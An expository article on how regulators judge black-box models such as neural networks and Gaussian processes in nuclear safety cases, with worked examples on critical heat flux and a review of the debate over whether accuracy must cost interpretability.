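# Accuracy and Explainability of Black-Box Models in Regulated Engineering Decisions

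## What regulators check and why some models are hard to check

Before a company may start up a nuclear reactor or put a new type of aircraft into service, a public authority has to agree that the design is safe enough. Much of the evidence comes from calculation, because engineers cannot stage every possible accident. For decades they used formulas and simulation programs that a specialist could, with patience, check line by line. Many now also use models fitted to data, chiefly neural networks and Gaussian processes, which often predict more accurately than the older formulas. Engineers call such a model a black box if a specialist can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Regulators have to decide whether to accept a black box's results in a safety decision, and on what evidence. Nuclear and aviation authorities have published more on this question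 than most others.

### The regulator's decision

A company that wants to build or operate a plant must demonstrate to the regulator that the plant is safe. The company submits an analysis, and a specialist on the regulator's staff, the reviewer, judges whether it demonstrates safety. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites. Under its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a revised edition issued for consultation, the licensee holds prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. An operator who buys a trained neural network from a supplier therefore remains responsible for its predictions.

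The submission is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British site licences require a safety case, and ONR expects companies to validate their calculation methods before relying on them in one. In the United States, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff treat their own safety evaluations as a kind of safety case. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019), a draft for public comment, distils some 40 years of NRC reviews of a single class of model. It defines credibility as all or nothing. A reviewer may trust one model more than another, but someone must finally accept or reject each one. The amount of evidence needed for acceptance depends on the use, and a model good enough for a student's homework may fall far short for a reactor.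 ONR calls the same idea a graded approach.

Rules are broadly either prescriptive or goal-setting. A prescriptive rule fixes the method or the number, such as a formula to use or a maximum temperature, while a goal-setting rule fixes the result and leaves the company to show how it will get there. British health and safety law mostly sets goals. Operators must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, and a company may depart from ONR's principles if it can show equivalent safety. The NRC's review plan contains definite numerical criteria, although following it is only one way to satisfy the underlying regulations. A neural network is ineligible under a rule that requires a particular formula until the rule changes, whereas a goal-setting rule allows the network but gives the reviewer less to go on in deciding what would be enough. A study for ONR found that the regulator's principles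 were sound for AI but that the guidance beneath them needed interpretation.

### Critical heat flux, and what a reviewer asks about it

In a pressurised-water reactor, water flows upward between long metal tubes filled with uranium fuel. Where the water boils on the metal, bubbles break away and cooler liquid replaces them, which removes heat very effectively. This stops working when the heat flow per unit of surface reaches a limit called the critical heat flux. Bubbles then seem to crowd together and keep the liquid off the metal, though Kaizer and colleagues note that nobody fully understands the mechanism. The fuel keeps producing heat at the same rate, but the heat now has to cross a layer of vapour, so the metal becomes much hotter and may weaken or melt. Boiling-water reactors have a related problem called dryout, in which the film of water on the tube disappears. According to ENSI,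 the Swiss nuclear regulator, the tube then probably oxidises much faster and may eventually lose its integrity.

Engineers express the margin as a ratio: the predicted critical heat flux at a point in the core, divided by the actual heat flux there. Suppose a model predicts 2.0 megawatts per square metre at a place where the fuel gives off 1.5. The ratio is 1.33, which looks comfortable. If the prediction is 40 percent too high, however, the true critical value is 1.43 and the true ratio is 0.95. The fuel has already lost its proper cooling while the calculation still shows a margin of a third. An error in the other direction endangers nobody, but it costs money, because the operator runs the reactor at lower power than necessary. (Fuel does not always fail the moment it passes the critical point, so the limit has some caution built in.)

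Under the NRC's review plan, there should be a 95 percent probability, at 95 percent confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach the critical point during normal operation and the upsets expected in a plant's lifetime. The lowest permitted ratio must therefore be far enough above 1 to cover the model's error. Kaizer and colleagues count 1,728 predictions at every time step for a test bundle of only 25 rods, which has 36 flow channels, each divided into 48 heights. The lowest of the predicted ratios determines whether the bundle meets the limit, so a model with an excellent average error can still fail if it is inaccurate in the part of the core where the ratio is lowest.

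A reviewer's questions about such a model would apply to almost any safety calculation. On the model's physical basis, Kaizer and colleagues ask why the developer chose these inputs and this mathematical form, and whether the predictions behave sensibly between the data points, without jumps or negative values. They do not demand a derivation from first principles, since they know of no complete one for critical heat flux. The test rig must also resemble the reactor, and ideally the measurements used to check the model were not used to fit it. NRC staff have most often accepted using 70 or 80 percent of the data for fitting and the rest for checking.

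Checking that a model is used within its range is harder than one might expect. A computer program usually sets separate limits on each of the model's inputs, such as pressure and flow. If all the low-pressure measurements come from tests at low flow, and all the high-pressure measurements from tests at high flow, a case with low pressure and high flow passes both checks even though no measurement lies near it. With six or more inputs, such empty regions are hard to picture. Kaizer and colleagues report that one engineer called the region where analysts expect to use a model a "hyper-jelly bean", which sits somewhere inside the box that the program checks. Under ONR's principles, companies should identify the limits of their data and justify any extrapolation beyond them.

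Regulators also examine uncertainty. In its guidance on accident analysis, the NRC asks for confirmation that the combined uncertainty of a program and its application stays below the design margin. ONR asks for studies of how much the conclusion changes when the assumptions, data or method change, and for enough caution to offset what remains unknown. Finally, the reviewer considers the consequences if the model is wrong. Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, which means several independent barriers so that no single failure causes harm. A model reasonably needs less proof if another barrier would catch its error.

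Neural networks are now part of this routine. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models in the CTF Subchannel*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict critical heat flux inside CTF, a program that calculates the flow of water between fuel rods. The training data came from an NRC database of 24,579 measurements gathered over more than 60 years. On measurements held back from training, networks with five inputs had an average error of 8.8 percent, against 20 percent for a widely used lookup table from 2006. But every measurement in the database comes from a single, evenly heated tube, whereas a reactor core contains bundles of rods, where water mixes between neighbouring channels and spacer grids disturb the flow. Furlong and colleagues therefore compared the networks with measurements on rod bundles and found that they mostly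 performed well there too. A reviewer would likewise have to check whether the training domain, meaning the range and combination of inputs in the data, covers the conditions in which the company wants to use the model.

Predicting critical heat flux is one of several uses for black-box models. Engineers also fit fast surrogate models to the results of slow simulations, such as those of airflow, and use them in place of the simulations. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that this adds a layer of opacity to simulators that are often opaque already. Other models monitor plant sensors for signs of a failing component. This may be the most active use in the nuclear industry, according to Håkansson and Blackett's (2025) review for the Swedish regulator, *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning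 for nuclear power plants*. Still others help inspectors find flaws in images of welds.

### Two kinds of learned model

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A layer therefore turns its input $x$ into $h = \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ holds the constants, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the final output is close to the measured values.

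A common choice of $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. With one input and two units, a network might compute

$$y = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x-1).$$

The output climbs to 1 at $x=1$, falls back to 0 at $x=2$ and reaches −1 at $x=3$. Anyone can follow a network this small, but nobody can follow one of working size. A network with five inputs and five hidden layers of 64 units each already has 17,089 weights and constants, and none of them stands for a bubble size or anything else an engineer could look up. Furlong and colleagues trained each of their designs 20 times, with different random starting weights and different samples of the data, and the average errors hardly differed. If 20 different sets of weights perform about equally well, no single weight can mean very much.

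The small network also does not indicate when its output is unreliable. If $y$ were a critical heat flux, the value −1 at $x=3$ would be nonsense, but the network outputs it in the same way as the value at $x=1$. *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning to Establish AI Trustworthiness in Nuclear Engineering* (Wu, 2023) lists use outside the training domain as one source of error in learned models, alongside noisy data, gaps in the data, an unsuitable network design and randomness in training. A plain network does not estimate the resulting uncertainty, but developers can add methods that do.

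A Gaussian process, by contrast, attaches an uncertainty to every prediction. It predicts by similarity: measurements taken under conditions like the new ones count for a lot, and measurements taken under very different conditions count for little. A function called the kernel, $k(x, x')$, says how similar two inputs are. The standard textbook is by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. For measurements without noise, and a prior mean of zero (the model's assumption before any data), the predicted mean and variance at a new point $x_*$ are

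$$m(x_*) = k_*^{\top} K^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^{\top} K^{-1} k_*.$$

Here $y$ lists the measured values, $K$ contains the kernel value for every pair of measured points, and $k_*$ contains the kernel values between the new point and each measured point.

The smallest case has a single measurement, $y=2$ at $x=0$, and the kernel $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$. Then $K$ is 1, the mean is $2\exp(-x^2/2)$, and the variance is $1-\exp(-x^2)$. At $x=1$ the mean is 1.21 and the variance is 0.63. At $x=3$ the mean is 0.02 and the variance is close to 1, its value before any data, which shows that the measurement has almost no influence there.

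Now keep the measurement and stretch the kernel to twice its width, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/8)$:

| Distance from the measurement | Mean, original kernel | Variance, original kernel | Mean, wider kernel | Variance, wider kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

At a distance of 1, changing the kernel has reduced the stated variance by almost two thirds without any new evidence. The measured values don't enter the variance formula either, as the online text *Gaussian Processes* points out. If the measurement had been 200 instead of 2, the variance at $x=1$ would still be 0.63. In practice, developers fit the kernel's width to the data, which helps. But they still choose the family of kernels, and in doing so they assume something about how smoothly the real quantity varies. If boiling changes abruptly between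 two measurements, a model with a smooth kernel will still predict a gradual change.

The two models are hard to check for different reasons. A reviewer cannot follow the calculation in any but the smallest neural networks. In a Gaussian process the calculation is explicit, but each prediction draws on all the data. For the tube database, one exact prediction would be a weighted sum of 24,579 measured values, with weights found by inverting a matrix of about 600 million kernel values, so engineers use approximations at that size. A reviewer who wants to know why a prediction is high gets a very long list of small contributions, which depend on a kernel that the developer has to justify.

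### Secrecy, complexity and missing physics

People call a model a black box for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The simplest reason is that the supplier will not disclose the formula or the weights. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) uses the term "closed box" only for a system whose outputs are all that one can obtain. Contracts and law can deal with secrecy. The supplier can show its files to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator can reject the application if the supplier refuses.

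A model can also be hard to check because it is complex. ISO/IEC call a model an "opaque box" when its structure and content do not show its workings in an intelligible form, and they note that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible. Publishing all 17,089 numbers of the network above would end the secrecy but would not show readers how it works.

A model can also lack a physical rationale: even if its formula is short and public, nobody can say why nature should follow it. Traditional models of critical heat flux come close to this. According to Kaizer and colleagues, known physics often informs their form, but reviewers give them no credit for physical insight beyond what the validation data demonstrate. In the extreme case, they write, a developer could guess the coefficients and the model would still be acceptable if its uncertainty had been quantified. This weakens a common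 objection to learned models, because if regulators have approved formulas without a full physical derivation for decades, the lack of one cannot by itself disqualify a neural network.

The comparison has limits, though. Developers of the older formulas often chose coefficients so that predictions would follow known physical trends, sometimes accepting a slightly larger error, and a reviewer could check those trends by plotting a few curves. The NRC also expects companies to provide a theory manual with their methods for accident calculations. A manual for a neural network could describe its layers and training in detail without explaining the physics of boiling. Missing physics is a worse problem in a complex model than in a simple formula, where a reviewer can at least see what is missing.

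The hybrid models that Furlong and colleagues tested are meant to keep some of that advantage. An established formula or lookup table makes the basic prediction, and a network only corrects it. The reviewer still cannot follow how the network computes the correction, but can see how far it moves the answer from a familiar one.

### Interpretable models, explanations and their readers

An interpretable model, such as a short formula or small decision tree, is simple enough in form for a person to follow its calculation directly. ISO/IEC use the term "simulatability" for a stricter standard, under which a person can apply the model's criteria mentally and arrive at its output. The two-unit network meets this standard but the related 17,089-parameter network does not, so the label "neural network" alone does not show whether a model is simulatable. Developers might choose interpretable models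 more often if they did not expect them to be less accurate, an expectation that researchers dispute.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that an analyst applies after training a model. Feature attribution, for example, divides a prediction among inputs such as pressure and flow. The explanation can be wrong about the model. An interpretable model doesn't need a post-hoc explanation, because its formula shows how it calculates each prediction.

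In ISO/IEC vocabulary, an explanation may express a rationale, meaning the causes that actually affected the output, or a justification, meaning information that would be enough to reach the same output whether or not the model used it. For example, an analyst might write that a predicted critical heat flux is low because the water already contains a lot of steam. That may be correct physics and still have no connection with what the network computed. In that case, the explanation lacks what researchers call faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model's computation, as opposed to how plausible it looks.

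Sources use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Wu applies "interpretability" to models that obey the known structure of their subject, such as an output that must always rise with a certain input. This is closer to having a physical rationale than to being easy to follow. ISO/IEC use "explainability" as the umbrella term and define it by whether a given human audience can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour.

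The words "given human audience" matter because people want explanations for different purposes. A developer wants to find a bug and can change the model afterwards. An operator in a control room has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to act on one warning from one sensor model. An accident investigator needs to reconstruct one output, which requires a record of the inputs and the exact model version at least as much as any explanation. The reviewer works before any of this happens and has to judge all the predictions the model will make across its permitted range, including those for combinations of inputs that nobody has yet met, so a convincing account of one prediction is of limited use.

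The reviewer is also the person least able to rely on a simplified explanation. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user can favour ease of understanding over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That may be reasonable for a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. But a reviewer is looking for the places where the model goes wrong, and an explanation that omits the model's odd behaviour for clarity will miss them.

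## Whether accuracy has to cost explainability in theory

If an interpretable model predicted as well as a neural network, a reviewer would have little reason to accept the network. An essay by the statistician Leo Breiman and a chart from a US military research agency are two well-known sources of the belief that interpretable models seldom predict as well.

### An essay and a chart

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Most assumed a form for the process that produced their data, often a linear formula, and drew conclusions from its coefficients. A minority, which he put at 2 percent, treated the process as unknown and looked for whatever function best predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the minority, but he thought its methods had a drawback, which he called the Occam dilemma: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

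Breiman had measurements to support this. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random forest, the method he preferred, takes a vote among perhaps 100 randomly varied trees. The forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten data sets he tried. The gap in error rates was wide for recognising letters (3.4 percent against 12.4 percent) and narrow for diagnosing diabetes (24.2 percent against 25.3 percent). Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

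But all the single trees came from CART, a 1984 procedure that adds questions one at a time and never searches for the best tree as a whole. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman tested CART and mistook its performance for that of decision trees in general. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees that CART misses.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used a chart of accuracy against explainability to launch a research programme on explainable AI, but none of the versions cited here plots measurements. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective applicants a version with neural networks at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the opposite end. Its explainability axis is labelled "notional". Three years later, Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial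 Intelligence Program*, wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and again called the graph notional. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, still used the word in 2021, the programme's last year. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had already complained that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units.

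The idea reached the nuclear industry in a less cautious form. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, by Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) at Idaho National Laboratory, calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability "inherent", without the earlier qualifier "seems". The caption on its copy of the chart describes the chart as "synthetic". The paper also reports the opposing view and tests the trade-off on data from a plant's pumps.

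Researchers can draw such a curve from measurements if they stay within one family of models. Shankar and Cohen (2026), in *Genetic Generalized Additive Models*, did so for models that predict Californian house prices. A generalized additive model adds up one curve per input,

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p),$$

so a reader can plot each curve and see what that input contributes. Shankar and Cohen had a program search for models with both low error and low complexity. Averaged over five runs, the most accurate models had a typical error of about \$65,000 and the least complex about \$73,000, so there was a trade-off. Yet a standard additive model, with a flexible curve for every input, was on average both less accurate and more complex than the most accurate models from the search. A developer who starts from a badly chosen model can improve both qualities at once.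 The complexity score combines the width of the model's confidence intervals with the share of inputs it uses, which is at best a rough stand-in for how well anyone understands it.

### The argument from a wider choice

The theoretical case for a trade-off is short. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, set it out formally. Let $H$ be all the models a developer is willing to consider, $H_I$ the interpretable ones among them, and $R(h)$ the error that model $h$ would make on average over new cases. Then

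$$\min_{h \in H} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H_I} R(h),$$

because the best interpretable model is itself a member of $H$. The inequality holds for any definition of interpretability, as long as someone can sort the models into those that qualify and those that do not.

The inequality requires that one set of models contain the other. A forest can consist of a single tree, so forests include trees. A neural network built from the units described earlier has a continuous output, while a decision tree's output jumps, so networks can approximate trees closely but do not include them. Much of the DARPA chart compares families like networks and trees, so the inequality does not directly apply to those comparisons.

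A more serious gap is that the inequality concerns the best model in each set, and nobody has that model. Developers have the one that fitted a limited sample best. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error of a learned model $\hat h$ into two parts:

$$R(\hat h) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - \min_{h \in H} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

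Approximation error comes from the model's form and remains however much data there is. Estimation error comes from scarce data, which lead the developer to pick the wrong model from the set of candidates. Widening that set can lower approximation error and never raises it, but it often raises estimation error, because a flexible model can also fit random noise in the sample.

In this invented example, a short formula and a large network both classify pump readings as healthy or faulty. The figures are the percentages of readings each misclassifies.

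| Model and amount of data | Error from form | Error from scarce data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, few data | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Network, few data | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Formula, many data | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| Network, many data | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The network becomes more accurate than the formula once there is enough data. Its form gives it an advantage of 0.8 points, which is outweighed until its extra error from scarce data falls below that amount. This extra error starts at 1.1 points and later drops to 0.15. The formula's error can never fall below 2.0 points. If the real relationship were as simple as the formula, though, both models would have the same error from form, and the network would have no advantage however much data there was.

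Accuracy and explainability conflict in some problems but not in others, so people on both sides of the debate have real results to support them. Walker and colleagues, citing earlier literature, list three conditions for the trade-off: the function is complex, the data are spread widely over the possible inputs, and there are enough data to support a complex model. Under the first condition, a simple model has a large error because its form can't match the function. The other two keep the complex model's estimation error small.

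### Rudin's case and the Rashomon set

Rudin made the best-known argument against this trade-off in 2018, calling it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict and urging developers to use interpretable models wherever a mistake could do serious harm. Part of the argument is that a post-hoc explanation must in practice differ from the black box somewhere, because one that matched it perfectly could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and its reader may not know which cases those are. Anyone looking for faults then has to check both the explanation and the black box.

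The rest of the argument concerns how people develop models. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Larger gains came when people could read a model, notice errors in the data and correct them. A comparison on a fixed data set does not measure this benefit. However, the example does not show that the final model has to be interpretable, since a team could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a network on the result.

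Rudin also gave a mathematical reason to expect simple models to do well. It starts from another of Breiman's observations, that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a linear formula, and usually many of these formulas have errors within 1 percent of the lowest. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

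Researchers now call the collection of good models the Rashomon set. In the notation of *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, it is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \epsilon \},$$

where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the error on the data plus any penalty for complexity, and $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest $L$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ typically allows a loss of 1 to 3 percent in accuracy. A related measure, the Rashomon ratio, is the share of the whole class that the good models occupy, as *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) defines it.

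Rudin (2025) explains why a large Rashomon set should include simple models. Models can be represented as points, with similar models close together. A large Rashomon set probably contains whole neighbourhoods of these points. If simple models are scattered densely enough that every neighbourhood of that size contains one, then at least one of the good models is simple. For instance, there are smoother functions near a wiggly polynomial, and some of them may be polynomials of lower degree.

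The conclusion depends on outcomes being noisy enough to make the set large and on simple models being able to approximate complex ones well. To see why noise matters, suppose a complicated curve describes some quantity exactly and the nearest straight line is typically off by 2 units. If the measurements scatter around the curve by 10 units, the curve's typical error is 10 and the line's is $\sqrt{10^2 + 2^2} \approx 10.2$, so a set that allows errors up to 3 percent above the curve's includes both. If the scatter is only 1 unit, the errors are 1 and about 2.2, and the line is no longer in the set. Scarce data can also make models indistinguishable, according to *VAR* (2025).

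Engineering problems differ a good deal in how noisy they are. Rudin calls a problem non-noisy if the inputs determine the outcome. Many surrogate modeling problems meet that definition, because the simulation being imitated gives the same answer every time it runs on the same inputs. A simple surrogate may still work well if the simulation responds smoothly, but the argument from noise gives no reason to expect it. Records of equipment failures are much noisier and closer to the cases Rudin had in mind.

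Not every set of similarly accurate models is evidence that a simple, accurate one exists. Furlong and colleagues trained a model repeatedly and got different weights with nearly equal errors, but Dziugaite and colleagues point out that two sets of weights can represent exactly the same function. Even if the functions differ, they may all be complicated.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, gave an early example in Rudin's favour in his comment on Breiman's essay. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs performed the same on test data, and that one readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data. They disagree partly because they define simple models differently. Breiman's were mostly linear formulas and CART trees, while Rudin's include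 additive models and carefully optimised trees, which are considerably more flexible. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also finds evidence of accuracy without loss of interpretability, particularly in tabular data, where each column already has a meaning.

### Images, effort and readability

Raw images and long signals are the hardest cases for Rudin's position. A single pixel in a picture of a weld means nothing, and a short formula of pixels is unlikely to recognise a crack. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate computer vision and language. A specialist can sometimes turn the raw signal into meaningful inputs first, but only if they know what to look for. In the 1970s Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which are lists of peaks that vary in length and can be long. He wrote 1,500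 yes-or-no questions based on what chemists look for, and a decision tree that used them was right 95 percent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

Another response is to build structure into the network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models that must pass every output through a library of concepts their developers fix before training. Two training runs still produce different weights, but both divide their outputs among the same concepts. This gives readers a stable vocabulary for discussing the model, but they still can't follow its calculation by hand, so the approach falls well short of the strict standard of simulatability. Turek reports that a technique borrowed from explanation research raised a network's accuracy at identifying aircraft from 87.5 to 88.9 percent. Explanation and accuracy can therefore help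 each other even in image classification, though the classifier was still a neural network.

Interpretable models can also take more computation to build. Dziugaite and colleagues describe a developer who wants a rule made of three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all hold. Finding a good rule of this form is computationally intractable in general, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The task becomes feasible if the developer accepts a much longer rule that combines many small clauses. With only 10 yes-or-no inputs there are already 8,000 possible clauses, so the resulting rule can be one that few people would want to read. Real problems can be easier than this worst case. Rudin describes a program that found the best possible short list of rules for a criminal-justice data set in under a minute. Shankar and Cohen's search involved roughly 20,000 model fits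 per run for a problem with eight inputs.

Rudin concedes that building an interpretable model takes extra effort, including analysts with training that many organisations lack, but argues that a flawed model is a greater burden in a high-stakes decision. That seems right for a calculation that a reactor's licence depends on, but less obviously right for a tool that only helps to schedule maintenance.

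People can also misunderstand a simple model. Breiman showed Colorado judges a large decision tree of court delays. One of its questions separated out a district with longer delays, and he overheard a judge say that the people there had been "dragging their feet". The judge had read the tree correctly, but a tree that predicts delay does not establish its cause, and the district might have had harder cases. Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue the same about formulas. If several fit equally well but use different inputs, none of them is a reliable picture of nature. Rudin agrees, and recommends other methods for finding causes. An engineer who picks a readable formula from a large Rashomon set can see exactly how it calculates, but the formula may still misrepresent the physics.

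### What mathematics cannot decide

In theory, greater accuracy sometimes requires giving up interpretability, but not always. Nobody can work out the size of the trade-off for a particular problem from theory alone, because the errors of the best possible interpretable model and the best possible black box are unknown. Developers have to fit both kinds of model and compare them. In 2018 Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, which would give reviewers that comparison. A stricter proposal would forbid the black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

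If a simple model matches a neural network's accuracy on a data set, then accuracy does not require giving up explainability for that data set. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that the developer did not search hard enough. A failed search is informative for small decision trees, because researchers can now list every good one, but they cannot do this for most other kinds of model.

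The theorems also assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Dziugaite and colleagues treat the training data as a random sample of the cases the model will later meet. A model of critical heat flux trained on single tubes and used on bundles of rods breaks that assumption, so neither the argument for complex models nor the argument for simple ones can be used to predict which will do better. Both arguments are also about average error. Two models in the same Rashomon set can have almost the same average error and still give different predictions at the hottest point of the core, where the safety limit applies.

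## How accurate interpretable and black-box models are on engineering data

Engineers have compared interpretable and black-box models on pump records, reactor simulations and boiling experiments. In some comparisons the interpretable model was as accurate as the black box, and in others its error was several times larger. The results differ partly because of how the researchers divided their data and chose the models' inputs.

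### Fouled pumps at the Salem plant

Walker and colleagues tested the trade-off on records from the Salem nuclear plant, whose two units each have six pumps that draw cooling water from the Delaware River. Grass and debris collect where the water enters the condenser and block the flow. This fouling reduces the plant's electricity output, but the pumps are not safety equipment. The models classified hourly readings as healthy or fouled from inputs such as motor current and bearing temperature.

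The simpler methods were a linear classifier, a decision tree, a basic Bayesian classifier and nearest neighbours, which labels a reading by a vote among the most similar stored readings. The complex ones were a neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many trees. Walker and colleagues scored each method by its recall, normally the share of fouled readings that a model catches. (Their definition reads more like the share of alarms that are correct, but they interpret a recall of zero in the usual way, as a model that calls everything healthy.)

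The researchers first split the readings at random, with 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing. Then they split by pump, training on some of the plant's six pairs and testing on the others. They also varied the number of healthy readings per fouled one. The table gives each method's median recall over many settings, on pumps the model had not seen. For the last two columns, they held back one pair for testing.

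| Method | Train on 5 pairs, equal classes | Train on 1 pair, equal classes | 3 healthy per fouled reading | 5 healthy per fouled reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Bayesian classifier | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Linear classifier | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

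The decision tree matched the neural network's recall when the data had equal numbers of healthy and fouled readings. The Bayesian classifier had the highest recall when the models were trained on only one pair of pumps. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones on pumps they had not been trained on. Recall is an incomplete basis for ranking the models because it does not count false alarms, so a model that always reported fouling would score a perfect 1.

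When healthy readings outnumbered fouled ones by five to one, the complex models had a clear advantage and the decision tree detected no fouled readings. The tree's settings probably explain much of this failure. Walker and colleagues let the tree divide a group of readings only if the group exceeded a minimum size, which they varied between 0.1 and 0.5. In common software, this means 10 to 50 percent of the training data. Fouled readings made up only a sixth of the data, so such a coarse tree would struggle to isolate a group in which they were the majority. Developers often give the rare class extra weight to counter this, but Walker and colleagues don't list that option among their settings. Developers can also discard surplus healthy readings, which is how the tree reached 0.98 in the first column.

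### How related data flatter flexible models

The random split is the easier test. Suppose a blockage lasts ten hours and produces ten nearly identical readings, each with a 20 percent chance of going into the test set. If one reading is in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. A model can therefore do well by memorizing the training readings, even if it has learned nothing about fouling in general.

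Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the test answers reaches the model when it should not. Flexible models gain most from it because they can store individual cases, which a linear formula with eight coefficients can't do. In the random split, nearest neighbours, which works entirely from stored cases, had a higher median recall than the linear classifier. On unseen pumps it did worse, with 0.81 against 0.88 in the first column. When Walker and colleagues plotted the inputs, the training and test data looked almost the same under the random split and very different under the split by pump.

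The right way to split the data depends on how the plant will use the model. A developer who wants to install it on new pumps should hold back whole pumps for testing. If it will only monitor the same pumps next year, the latest year of data is a better test. The same reasoning applies to laboratory data, where measurements from one rig share its instruments and quirks, and to surrogate models, where an analyst may have run a simulation many times with tiny changes.

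### Formulas from Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Panczyk, Erdem and Radaideh (2025), in *Opening the Black-Box*, tried to get a formula out of a network. An ordinary network's nonlinear function is fixed, but a Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns its functions, each a curve of one variable. It takes its name from a theorem that any continuous function of $n$ variables on a bounded range can be written as

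$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{q=1}^{2n+1} \Phi_q\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \phi_{q,p}(x_p)\right),$$

where every $\Phi_q$ and $\phi_{q,p}$ is a function of one variable. After training, a program replaces each learned curve with a similar standard function, such as a logarithm or a tangent. The result is an equation that anyone can evaluate with a calculator.

Panczyk and colleagues compared these equations with ordinary networks on eight nuclear data sets, training on 70 percent of each. They found the two comparable overall, except when one model had to predict many outputs at once. The table shows the test results for the three data sets they discuss in most detail. The last four rows come from simulations of a small boiling-water core.

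| Predicted quantity | Average error, formula | Average error, network | $R^2$, formula | $R^2$, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical heat flux | 7.1% | 1.5% | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| Temperature at the centre of the fuel | 0.57% | 0.70% | 0.996 | 0.953 |
| Neutron multiplication factor | 1.08% | 0.44% | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| Enthalpy-rise factor of the hottest channel | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.950 | 0.982 |
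| Peak power of any fuel pin | 7.9% | 2.6% | 0.912 | 0.971 |
| Peak power factor in the radial direction | 0.80% | 0.75% | 0.780 | 0.472 |

For critical heat flux, Panczyk and colleagues write that the network is only slightly better, by 0.009 in $R^2$. This measure is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

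The measured values vary so much that even a mediocre model accounts for most of the variation. The formula leaves 0.99 percent of it unexplained, 14 times the network's 0.07 percent. The formula's average percentage error is nearly five times the network's, and a reactor operator would need extra margin to cover that error.

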